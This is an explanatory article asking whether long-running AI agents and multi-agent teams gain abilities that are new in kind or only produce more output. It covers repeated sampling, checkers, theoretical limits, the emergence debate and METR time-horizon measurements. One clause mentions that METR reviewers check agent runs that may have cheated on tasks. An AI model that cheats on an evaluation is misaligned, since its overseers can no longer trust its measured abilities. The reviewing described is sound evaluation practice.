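# Do long-running teams of AI agents gain new capabilities, or only more output?

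## What do single-shot use, a long run and a team of agents each mean?

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces more text, a small piece at a time. The familiar way to use one is to type a question and read the answer. Software companies now also put a model in a loop, give it tools such as a web browser or a command line, and let it work on a task for hours or days, sometimes with dozens of copies working on parts of the same job. A model that works in such a loop is called an AI agent. People disagree about whether long runs and teams of agents can do things that the model could not do in a single answer, or only do more of the same for more money. Some of the disagreement arises because "a single answer" and "a team of agents" can each mean several quite different set-ups.

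### Tokens, the context window and reasoning

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. To write an answer, a model computes one token from all the text in front of it, adds that token to the text, and repeats. The context window is the maximum amount of text the model can work from at once. *Context windows*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, likens the window to working memory, as opposed to the body of text used in training. Everything in an exchange takes up room in the window, including the instructions, earlier messages, tool descriptions, tool results and the model's own output. Anthropic's current models have a window of a million tokens, enough for several long novels, and can write at most 128,000 tokens in one response. Accuracy and recall fall as the window fills, an effect that engineers call context rot.

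Most current models also write a good deal of reasoning before they answer. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says this reasoning can run from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens, depending on the problem. Developers can set the reasoning effort on a scale whose full range is "none" to "max". They cannot read the raw reasoning, but they pay for it, and it takes up room in the context window like any other text. Reasoning lets the model work through a problem in steps, with later steps building on earlier results. The model can also try an approach, find the flaw and abandon it before writing anything the user will see.

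### Five ways of using one model

A small invented task shows how the ways of working differ. A club has a program that prints the members with birthdays in the next seven days. In the last days of December it leaves out everyone born in early January, and the club's secretary wants that fixed.

In the simplest use, the secretary pastes the twenty lines of the relevant function and the complaint into one prompt, and the model sends back one reply containing a new function. With reasoning switched off, the model starts writing code at once, and nobody has run that code when the reply arrives. The model will probably find the fault. The program looks up each birthday only in the current year, so on 29 December it treats a birthday on 2 January as long past.

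Long reasoning adds text to that exchange, between the prompt and the answer. The model works through its draft on a few dates and finds that the program will crash on any member born on 29 February, because most years have no such day. It rewrites the function before answering. Everything in the better answer came from the prompt and from training. Both uses count as single-shot, because the secretary sends one prompt and takes one answer, with no tools, outside feedback or second attempt.

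The third way, repeated sampling, adds attempts. The secretary sends the same prompt twenty times and gets twenty functions. They differ because the model picks its tokens partly at random, but no attempt uses the text of another. If each attempt is right with probability *p*, independently of the rest, then at least one of *k* attempts is right with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. With *p* at 20 percent, ten attempts have about an 89 percent chance of including a right answer, but someone still has to pick it out. The secretary could take the version that most attempts agree on; Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide from late 2024 that supplied much of the field's vocabulary, lists running one task several times under the name "voting". Or the secretary could run all twenty functions with the date set to 29 December and keep one that prints the right names. Running them adds information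 from outside the model, so a gain from sampling plus tests is partly due to the tests.

An agent receives outside information while it works. The software around the model, called the harness, sends it the complaint and a list of tools for opening files, editing files and running commands. The model requests the membership list, and the harness opens it, adds the contents to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back. Some dates in the list read 1990-01-02 and others 02/01/1990, and the program silently skips those in the second format. The model could not have discovered this from the twenty lines alone. It edits the program, has the harness run it for 29 December, gets an error message, edits again and has it rerun. It stops when the output looks right or when it reaches a preset step limit. This cycle of acting, observing the result and deciding what to do next is called the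 agent loop. Anthropic calls the result of each step "ground truth", and warns in the same guide that autonomy raises costs and lets errors compound.

The fifth way divides the work among several agents. An orchestrator agent receives the secretary's complaint. It sends one agent a description of what the program should print, without the code, and asks for tests. It sends another agent the code and the membership list. The two agents return eight tests and a repaired program. A reviewing agent runs the tests on the program and reports that the one for 29 February fails. The orchestrator forwards the report to the agent that made the repair, and that agent's second version passes. The orchestrator then writes to the secretary. Each agent has its own context window, and the orchestrator's contains only the instructions it sent and the reports it received, not the other agents' false starts.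 The tests also come from an agent that never saw the repair, so they are less likely to miss the same cases.

Anthropic's *Multiagent orchestration* gives a sample configuration for nearly the same team, in which an "Engineering Lead" delegates code review and test writing. The agents keep separate conversation histories but share one set of files, so a reviewer can open the program without anyone pasting it into a message. The lead runs on a large model and its two helpers on a smaller one. In practice, teams often mix models, which complicates any comparison with one model working alone.

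A small task such as making a birthday list doesn't justify a team of agents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about fifteen times as many. Dividing the work is more likely to be worth the extra tokens on jobs with many separable pieces. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent, gives the example of converting 500 files from one form to another.

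The five ways are cumulative. An agent in a team also reasons at length, usually gets several tries, and has tools. So when a team solves a problem that a single answer did not, the cause could be longer reasoning, extra attempts, outside information or the division of labour, and we can't tell which from the result alone. Finding out whether the capability is new in kind takes a separate test.

### How a run outlasts its context window

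"Long-running" can mean at least three things, which the software engineer Osmani (2026) distinguishes in *Long-running Agents*. The first is reasoning over many dependent steps, which relies mostly on the model. The second is a process that runs for hours or days and calls the model perhaps thousands of times, which relies mostly on the harness. The third is an agent that outlives any one task and accumulates memory of its user. In what follows, "run" is used in the second sense, for one continuous piece of agent work from the first instruction to the final output.

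A day's work does not fit in any context window now available. Every file the agent opens and every error message it gets stays in the conversation, so the harness eventually has to remove something. The least drastic option is to delete old tool results, on the assumption that an agent rarely needs the full text of a file it opened three hours ago. Compaction goes further and replaces the conversation so far with a summary written by the model. The agent can also keep notes in files outside the window and open them when it needs them. The lead agent in Anthropic's research system saved its plan to such a memory at the outset, because the harness would cut off anything beyond 200,000 tokens and the plan might be lost.

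All of these involve guessing what the agent will need later. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that these decisions can be irreversible, because a detail dropped from a summary is lost if nobody stored the original. The company's remedy is to keep a complete log of the session outside the context window, from which the agent can fetch any stretch of past events. The agent can then recover a dropped detail, but only if it realises that it should look.

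The most drastic method is to end the session and start another with an empty window. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's own statement of the problem, that "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." Whatever the new session needs must therefore be on disk. Osmani describes a bare version that programmers call the Ralph loop, which a short script can run:

1. Pick the next unfinished item from a task list.
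2. Build a prompt from that item, the relevant context and any standing notes.
3. Call the agent.
4. Run the tests.
5. Append what happened to a progress file.
6. Mark the item as done, failed or blocked, and go back to the first step.

If the birthday fix were one item in the overhaul of a large membership system, the progress file might read: "The year-end fault is repaired. The code now handles both date formats in the list. The test for 29 February still fails." An agent with none of the earlier work in its context window can continue from this note and the code. Anthropic's version for large programming projects adds an initializer agent, which runs once at the start. It expands the user's request into a list of features and writes a script that sets up the workspace for every later session. In each of those sessions, a coding agent works on one feature, runs the tests, leaves a note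 and saves its changes.

Newer models can make parts of the harness unnecessary, so an ability that seems to come from the harness may later come from the model alone. Anthropic's engineers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up tasks too early as it neared the end of its context window, so they added context resets to the harness. When they used the same harness with Claude Opus 4.5, the model no longer did this, and they wrote that the resets "had become dead weight."

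### Orchestrators, workers and checkers

Most multi-agent systems use the same few roles under different names. An orchestrator (also "lead agent", "planner" or "root") divides the task, assigns the parts and assembles the results. Workers, or subagents, each do one part. A checker tests what they produce. Osmani reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, settled on planners, workers and judges after it had problems with two designs in which agents of equal rank shared files.

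A worker starts with only the text the orchestrator sends it, so much depends on that text. Anthropic's engineers concluded that each worker needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Their early orchestrators sent instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker studied the 2021 car-chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

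The orchestrator need not direct every move itself. In Claude Code it can write a script, which Anthropic calls a dynamic workflow, and the script then launches the agents, holds their intermediate results and returns only the final answer to the orchestrator's window. (In its 2024 guide Anthropic had used "workflow" for the opposite of an agent, a system whose path a programmer fixes in advance. The word now covers both, and "multi-agent workflow" usually means any arrangement in which several agents divide a task and exchange results.)

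A checker can be a test suite, which runs the program and reports what happened, or a second model, which reads the program and gives an opinion. Unless the second model has its own tools, it adds a fresh look but no new facts. The fresh look has some value because, as Osmani notes, models tend to grade their own work too generously. InfoQ (2026) describes an Anthropic harness built on this idea, in which one agent generates a design and another evaluates it, for five to fifteen rounds and up to four hours. Anthropic's *Introducing dynamic workflows in Claude Code* describes a more elaborate process in which some agents attack a problem from independent angles, others try to refute what they found, and the rounds continue until the answers converge. Anthropic says this lets a workflow reach "results a single pass can't", but it is describing its own product, and agreement among copies of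 one model can also mean that they share a mistake.

### A moving baseline

The meaning of a single pass in that comparison is changing. A few years ago it meant the first of the five ways, an answer with no reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra now reject any request to turn reasoning off, so that way no longer exists for them. OpenAI also sells a "pro" mode, which does more model work within one request and bills for all of it.

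*Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* describes Deep Think, a mode of Google's Gemini models, as generating many ideas at once and revising or combining them before it gives one answer. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, calls this parallel reasoning. The user types one question and gets one reply, but the process is closer to repeated sampling, except that one attempt can use ideas from another. A single request can now also run a team of agents. With a setting that OpenAI offers developers, a root agent can launch a tree of subagents, exchange messages with them, wait for their results and write the final response itself. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes GPT-6 Astra as trained to divide work among subagents that run in parallel.

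So the number of prompts a user types is a poor guide to how much work went into the answer. A 2024 study that found agents did much better than single answers may have taken those answers from a model that could not reason at length, and repeating the study with a current model could give a different result. The agents' advantage could shrink, because a current model does some of what the agent used to add within a single answer, or it could grow, because a better model also makes a better agent.

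## What would count as a capability that is new in kind?

A team of agents may solve a problem that a single answer got wrong without gaining any ability that the model lacked. Here, "new in kind" means beyond what single-shot use of the same model could reach with any feasible number of attempts. People who argue about agents usually have more than that in mind, including the price and who deserves the credit. Three tests keep these matters apart:

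1. The attempts test: does the workflow solve tasks that the same model would not solve in any feasible number of single attempts?
2. The cost test: does the advantage survive an equal-cost comparison, in which both ways of working get the same number of tokens or the same money?
3. The source test: does the gain come from the workflow, or from a newer model, an outside checker or a guiding human?

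The attempts test and the cost test overlap. A workflow that passes the attempts test has already beaten repeated sampling at equal cost, because the amount it spent would also have been a feasible budget for single attempts. For such a workflow, the cost test adds information only when the comparison is with a stronger alternative, such as one agent that works for longer or one answer with more reasoning. A workflow that fails the attempts test can still be worth buying if it achieves for ten dollars what repeated sampling achieves for a thousand.

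### How far repeated attempts go

If each of *k* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^*k*, so, as in the birthday example, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand tries will probably seem unable to solve it if tested only once. But it has about a 63 percent chance of solving it at least once in 1,000 attempts, and about a 95 percent chance in 3,000.

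In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) tried this with up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02 percent of a set of competitive programming problems on the first attempt, and 7.1 percent when any success in 10,000 attempts counted. If the chance of success had been 0.02 percent on every problem, the formula would have given 86 percent. The successes must therefore have come from a minority of problems that the model could sometimes solve, while its chance on the rest was far smaller or zero. We can't infer *p* for a particular problem from an average success rate, so we have to apply the attempts test to each task separately.

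Brown and colleagues point out that any model that gives every sequence of tokens some probability will eventually solve everything if it has unlimited attempts. So a lot depends on how many attempts count as "feasible". AlphaCode, a system for competitive programming, was still improving at a million samples per problem, so a million attempts is feasible at least where each attempt takes little compute and a computer can test the results.

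Failures are harder to interpret. The eight models of the Pythia family solved none of the programming problems in 10,000 attempts per problem. At 95 percent confidence, *n* failures in a row rule out only success rates above about 3/*n*, so the models could still have a success rate of up to about 3 in 10,000 on each problem. Showing that a task is impossible for a model takes an argument about how the task is built, not just sampling.

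The same experiments also show why the cost and source tests matter. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software faults, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek repaired 15.9 percent with one attempt and 56 percent with 250. The best system on the market at the time repaired 43 percent with one attempt. Each attempt was a full agent run with tools. In a separate price comparison, five attempts with the DeepSeek model repaired more faults than one attempt with GPT-4o and cost less than a third as much. But a fault counted as repaired if any attempt passed the project's own tests, so the gain came from repetition together with a very good checker.

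### A problem with 50 stages

Suppose a problem has 50 stages, and the model gets each stage right half the time, independently of the others. One attempt at the whole problem succeeds with probability 0.5^50, about 9 in 10^16. At a million attempts a second, the first success would take about 36 years on average.

Now suppose something checks each stage as the model finishes it, so the model can redo a failed stage before going on. A stage takes two tries on average, so the whole problem takes about 100 stage attempts, which is as much work as two attempts at the whole problem. Fewer than one run in a hundred takes more than 130. In general, if stage *i* succeeds with probability *p*ᵢ, the average number of attempts at the whole problem without checks is the product of all the 1/*p*ᵢ, while the average number of stage attempts with checks is only their sum.

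*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a result close to this one. Its generator writes a string of *D* random bits, and only the all-zero string is correct. On average, writing whole strings until one passes takes 2^*D* × *D* calls to the generator, while checking each bit as it is written and redoing the wrong ones takes 2*D*. With *D* = 50, that is about 6 × 10^16 calls against 100.

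The checked workflow passes the attempts test by a margin that no plausible fall in prices will close. It can be called a new capability, because a customer wants the whole problem solved and nobody could have got that from this model before the checks. It can also be called an old capability made usable, because the model could already do every stage. The first description is a better guide to what a system can deliver, and the second to where it will keep failing. If one of the 50 stages has a success rate of one in a billion, the workflow needs about a billion tries at that stage. Checking and retrying remove the penalty for length, but they can't supply a missing idea.

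The example is less ambiguous on the source test, because all of the gain depends on the check. A team needs the check to identify which stages to redo, and a single agent with the same check would do as well.

The example may also understate what current models can do without a workflow. If a model that reasons at length reliably recognises its own errors, it can redo failed stages within one answer, and single-shot use already solves the 50-stage problem. A workflow then helps mainly where the check needs outside information, as when the birthday program had to run on the club's real membership list.

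### When the checker is weak or missing

Without any check, an agent has to accept the first result at every stage, and the chance of success falls back to 9 in 10^16. For some tasks, no method can avoid this. Botta and colleagues construct a generator that contains a secret string of bits. A query reveals something about the secret only if it matches the whole string, so near misses don't help, and every method needs at least 2^(*D*−1) calls on average. In another of their constructions, a finished answer is quick to check, but finding one is NP-hard, which means at least as hard as a large class of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

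The stage checker in their theorems is also demanding, because it accepts a partial answer only if some continuation leads to a right answer. A test suite checks less than this, since it can confirm that a function works but not that the program's design can accommodate the next forty functions.

Voting can sometimes replace a checker. If each stage is a yes-or-no decision and the model is right 60 percent of the time, 301 independent votes per stage give about a 99 percent chance of getting all 50 stages right. That takes about 15,000 stage attempts. At 50 percent accuracy, extra votes don't help, and below 50 percent they make the result worse. Real votes are also not independent, because copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) reports on three models that each answered 150 questions 16 times. The majority was right in 78.4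 percent of cases. When it was wrong, the right answer was among the 16 only 43 percent of the time, so in the other cases even a perfect judge of the existing answers would have failed. Voting also works less well when many different answers are valid, because the correct votes are split among them. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) tested two trained versions of a model on causal reasoning problems with many valid answers. It found that the gains from voting levelled off after 16 samples, while selection by a symbolic checker kept improving.

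The quality of the checker matters a great deal. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a small model answered school mathematics problems 32 times each, and the only thing that varied was the method of choosing among the answers:

| How the answer was chosen | Share right |
|---|---|
| One sample, no choice | 20.9% |
| Majority vote | 45.5% |
| Perfect checker | 77.2% |
| Checker with 10% of verdicts reversed | 53.1% |
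| Checker with 30% of verdicts reversed | 28.7% |
| Checker with 50% of verdicts reversed | 21.1% |

More attempts do not make up for a checker that accepts wrong answers. Suppose an attempt is right with probability *p*, and the checker accepts right answers with probability *T* and wrong ones with probability *F*. The share of accepted answers that are right is *pT* / (*pT* + (1 − *p*)*F*), however many attempts the model makes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) works out a case with *p* = 0.4, *T* = 0.9 and *F* = 0.47, where this share is 56 percent. Running the same checker many times and taking the majority verdict lowers the share to 50 percent, because most of the wrong answers in this case are ones the checker accepts more than half the time.

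In the 50-stage problem, such errors compound. If the checker accepts every right result and one in ten wrong results, an accepted stage is right 91 percent of the time, and all 50 are right less than 1 percent of the time. A 90 percent chance of solving the whole problem requires a checker that accepts only about one in 500 wrong results. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty et al., 2025) shows that seemingly harmless checker errors can make standard methods fail as a text gets longer, and that a method that sometimes goes back and erases earlier work is more robust. A later section covers how errors accumulate in real runs.

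A checker's mistakes can even make extra attempts harmful. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) assigns a penalty to code that passes its tests but contains a subtle fault. The easy tasks are solved within a few attempts. On the hard tasks that remain, a solution that passes is more likely to be wrong, so the expected harm from each further sample soon exceeds the expected benefit.

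### What more steps can compute

The 50-stage example assumes that the model has some chance of writing the whole answer directly. For certain problems, there is a theoretical reason to doubt this assumption.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which have a fixed number of layers. To produce one token, the model passes the text through those layers once, however hard the question is. Theorists widely conjecture that a fixed number of parallel steps is not enough to work out the final order of five cups in a row after a long enough list of instructions for rearranging them. A model that writes down the order after every instruction has a much easier task, because each token it writes becomes input for the next pass, and each pass has to make only one small change. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that for problems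 like this one, a number of written steps proportional to the length of the list is enough.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, work out what different amounts of intermediate writing add as the input grows:

- With no intermediate steps, a transformer can solve only problems in a class that theorists call TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers of simple gates can solve.
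- If the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input length, the gain is slight.
- If it grows in proportion to the input length, the transformer can imitate any finite-state machine, such as the one that tracks the cups.
- If it grows as a polynomial in the input length, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which is the usual definition of a tractable problem.

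These results come with conditions. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that it is still unknown whether TC⁰ is smaller than the class of tractable problems. The theorems concern what a network could compute with some setting of its weights, and training may never find that setting. They also let the input grow without limit, while every real context window is finite.

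Repeated sampling cannot always make up for chains of reasoning that are too short. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which the model sees a list of links between points and must decide which of two points connects to a starting point. Under a standard conjecture, one sufficiently long chain of reasoning solves the task, while a majority vote over many very short chains does hardly better than a coin toss, even if the number of chains grows as any polynomial in the size of the problem. Extra attempts add no depth because counting votes is itself a shallow computation. The paper also shows, in a simplified model of reasoning, that the number of shorter attempts needed on some networks grows exponentially with the number of junctions, because each attempt has to guess at every junction.

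Experiments with real models point the same way. On these tasks, Mirtaheri and colleagues found ranges in which it took many extra chains to make up for a slightly shorter chain of reasoning. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) compared reasoning with voting on long sequences of simple operations, using the same number of tokens for each, and voting brought only a marginal gain. By contrast, earlier work had found parallel sampling highly competitive on mathematics and common-sense questions.

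This is the clearest theoretical case of something that many short attempts can't replace, but the advantage comes from long reasoning, which still counts as single-shot use. The argument extends to long runs, which can continue past the limit of one response as long as the agent's notes preserve the intermediate results.

*Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) proves that one agent can carry out any team's procedure by playing each member in turn, if its context window has room for everybody's work. The total computation is the same, up to a constant factor. In theory, then, a team can't solve anything that such an agent couldn't, but it can sometimes save time. For example, a team can cut the list of cup instructions into parts, let each agent work out the net effect of one part, and combine the results. With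 *N* instructions and *w* agents, this takes roughly *N*/*w* + log *w* sequential steps, where a single agent needs about *N*. But if the question is who is the friend of somebody's boss, the second lookup has to wait for the first, so dividing the facts among agents saves no time. Real context windows are limited, so a team can also handle material that one agent couldn't hold all at once. Experiments are needed to show whether teams do better in practice with the same amount of computation.

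### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have had a similar argument about larger models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described tasks on which models scored close to chance until they reached a certain scale, and then scored far above chance. The paper compared this to a phase transition, like water turning to ice.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps result from how researchers score the models. Their explanation uses the same arithmetic as the 50-stage problem. If a model improves smoothly from 90 to 99 percent on each stage, its success on all 50 together rises from 0.5 to 60 percent. Counting only finished problems therefore makes steady improvement on the stages look like a sudden new ability.

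"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in ability come from how results are scored. In the GPT-3 family's arithmetic, the sudden improvement became gradual when the scoring counted wrong digits instead of wholly correct answers. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance. In a large collection of benchmark tasks, more than 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two all-or-nothing measures. The paper also produced sudden "abilities" on purpose in image networks, by scoring smoothly improving results against a cutoff. It did not claim that real emergence is impossible.

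The main reply is *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, by Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024). They trained more than 30 models and compared them by pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text. On four of twelve test sets, including the MMLU exam questions, performance stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. For the two of these sets that consist of exam questions, they also used continuous measures, such as the probability the model gave to the right choice, and still found the turning point.

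Later work has supported parts of both positions. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained the same addition model from different random starting points, and the results fell into separate clusters even under a continuous measure. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), the same ability can appear at random points in training, though earlier on average in larger models. By contrast, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites a study in which continuous measures made results on five common benchmarks more than 80 percent predictable from a ten-thousandth of the final computing power. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, concludes that the choice of metric explains some of the reported cases but not all.

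The dispute is about training larger models, but the same arithmetic applies to multi-stage workflows. A harness that makes each stage slightly more reliable can produce a large jump in finished tasks, so a careful study also reports the success rate at each stage. The jump may still be real. A proof with one false step doesn't prove its theorem, so the all-or-nothing score is the right one for proofs.

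### Why no capability scale settles the question

The available scales of capability can usually rank systems, but they can't measure the gaps between them, so they can't show whether a workflow's advantage is big enough to call a leap. A student who gets six answers right is probably better at mathematics than one who gets four, but that doesn't make her 50 percent better, because the two extra questions might be trivial or might take years of study.

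More elaborate scales have the same weakness. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, by assuming that every benchmark score follows the same type of S-shaped curve as capability rises. On a standard S-shaped curve, a rise from 27 to 50 percent counts as one unit of capability, and a rise from 50 to 88 percent counts as two. Another curve could fit the scores about as well but space the models differently.

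Time horizons, which measure the length of task that an agent can complete, at least come in real units. METR, a group that tests AI systems, put the 50 percent time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 at 719. Measured in minutes, that update was a larger advance than all earlier progress combined, but measured in doublings it added only about 1.3 to the many that came before. One reason to prefer doublings is that people often take many times longer over a task that seems only somewhat harder. But the measurements fit both descriptions, so they can't show whether the update was a leap.

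The three tests avoid this problem by counting attempts and money, since a thousand attempts are ten times a hundred on any scale. But attempts and dollars measure something narrower than capability, and the limit of what is feasible shifts as models become cheaper.

### Three hard cases

No current Claude model can write a million-token book in one response, because responses stop at 128,000 tokens, so a workflow that produces one passes the attempts test by default. But the length is only more output, since a person could get it by typing "continue" eight times. A fairer test would compare the workflow with a simple loop that repeats "continue", given the same number of tokens, on writing a book whose thirtieth chapter agrees with its second. If the workflow produces consistent books and the loop never does, the consistency may be new in kind.

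Whether a search over a million candidates counts as new in kind depends on whether later candidates build on earlier ones. If the model writes a million independent candidates and a program picks the best, the search is repeated sampling. If each candidate has a one-in-a-million chance of success, the search succeeds 63 percent of the time, largely because of the program that does the picking. At a cent per candidate it costs $10,000, which a company can afford but most students can't. If each round of candidates starts from the best of the round before, the search resembles the 50-stage problem, and it may reach results that a million independent tries would almost certainly miss. Testing this would require running the search again with the same budget and scoring program, but without letting later candidates build on earlier ones.

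The last case is a proof that a team of agents finds on the third day. The date alone is weak evidence of a new capability. If the agents made independent attempts throughout, one of them just happened to succeed that day, and spending the same money on single attempts might have worked as well. The evidence is stronger if the proof relies on lemmas from the first day that the agents found by studying their failures. A proof checker can verify that each lemma is correct, but not that it helps to prove the theorem. The log of the run should show whether the agents chose the lemmas or a mathematician following the run did. The attempts test would then require giving the same model the conjecture and making single attempts until they had used as much money as the team did. If there were 10,000 attempts and all of them failed, the success rate would probably be below 3 in 10,000, but a million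 attempts might still be enough to find a proof.

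## How long do agents run, and how long a task can they finish?

If a run produces a proof on its third day, we know how long the agents ran but not how much work they did. An agent that starts a six-hour test and waits for the result adds six hours to its run but uses hardly any tokens. Twenty agents working for one hour can use as many tokens as one agent working for twenty. We can't work out from hours or tokens how long a skilled person would have needed for the same task, which is usually what people want to know when they ask how long a task AI can handle.

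Companies tend to publish whichever of these three numbers they have. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, repeats Anthropic's statement from late 2025 that Claude had worked alone for more than 30 hours on an office messaging app like Slack. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives OpenAI's total for all the agents that one researcher uses in a day. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* gives the budget of a METR test but no clock time.

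| Case | Clock time | Cost | Human time for the same work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's design harness, in which one agent generates and another evaluates | up to 4 hours | – | – |
| Claude building an app like Slack, late 2025 | more than 30 hours | – | – |
| All agents working for one OpenAI researcher, one day in autumn 2026 | about 46 agent-hours, with several agents at once | $2,400 (median) | – |
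| Claude Opus 4.8 speeding up the training of a small language model, 2026 | – | up to $10,000 | about 24 hours |

Cursor and others have had teams of agents work on a single program for much longer than 30 hours. A later section covers what they built.

The last row comes from METR's attempt to relate spending to human work, using the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people put in about 16 hours for each one-percent gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then had six models work on the same problem, starting from a record set in March 2026, with up to $10,000 per run. Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 percent, which would have cost about $3,750 in human work. METR calls the budget at which agents and people give equal value the "expenditure horizon". Below that budget, agents give more value for the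 money. Its estimates for the six models ranged from $0 to $3,300, though METR stresses that the human cost is very uncertain.

### How METR measures the length of a task

METR's better-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an agent has a given chance of completing. It doesn't include how long the agent takes or how much it costs to run. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading it as the time an agent can work unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions, so an agent might finish a task that takes a person twelve hours in two or three.

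The measurement has four steps:

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. They have about five years' experience on average, and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The length of the task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses estimates.
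2. The agent makes six independent runs at each task, up to a limit on tokens and time. A program scores the results, and human reviewers look at any run that may have cheated.
3. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, which relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent is the 50 percent time horizon. The 80 percent horizon is the length at which it crosses 80 percent.

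The curve for the probability of success is *P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*), where *t* is the human time for the task, *h* is the 50 percent horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *P* to 0.8 gives an 80 percent horizon of *h* / 4^(1/*b*), so a shallow curve puts the two horizons far apart. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent. Those two numbers imply that *b* is about 0.6, and that the model would complete 71 percent of one-hour tasks and 28 percent of 24-hour tasks. The same curve would put the 99 percent horizon at about seven seconds, but an extrapolation that far is unreliable. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty ones could spoil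 the result.

A model with a 50 percent horizon of a given length can succeed every time on some tasks of about that length and fail every time on others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours when METR looked at its results on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours. It succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. For the attempts test, six failures in a row are consistent with a success rate of up to about 39 percent, so GPT-5 might have solved some of the tasks it always failed if it had been given a few dozen more tries.

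METR counts work as one long task only if it can't be split into short parts and done in parallel. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people (or a thousand calls to a model) could do them at once. It treats a search through ten million words for a few relevant facts the same way. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried. By this rule, the 500-file conversion that Anthropic recommends for a team of agents is a short task, however many tokens it uses. The ability to finish a long task is therefore closer to what people mean by a new capability than the ability to run for a long time.

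METR designed its time horizon measure to compare models, and it is much less informative about workflows. When METR moved its tests from one software platform to another, it ran three models on the new set of tasks on both platforms. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 56 minutes on the old platform and 57 on the new one, and OpenAI's o3 had 116 and 119. On the same set of tasks, the horizon rose about ninetyfold between the GPT-4 of March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.5. Because changing platforms made so little difference, most of that growth has to be attributed to newer models. METR wasn't comparing one agent with a team, so these results don't show what a team would add.

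### From minutes to a working week

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, contains the newest measurements. It adds tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Faisal takes these figures from the news site The Information, so they are third-hand, but they fit the earlier measurements. At that rate, METR's February figure of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 would double twice by September, to 48 hours.

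METR began publishing horizons 20 months earlier. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) proposed the measure because agents seemed to struggle more with stringing actions together than with single steps, as in the 50-stage problem. At that time, the horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR later found doubling times of 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024.

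| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours, later revised to 4.9 | 2.8 to 12 hours |
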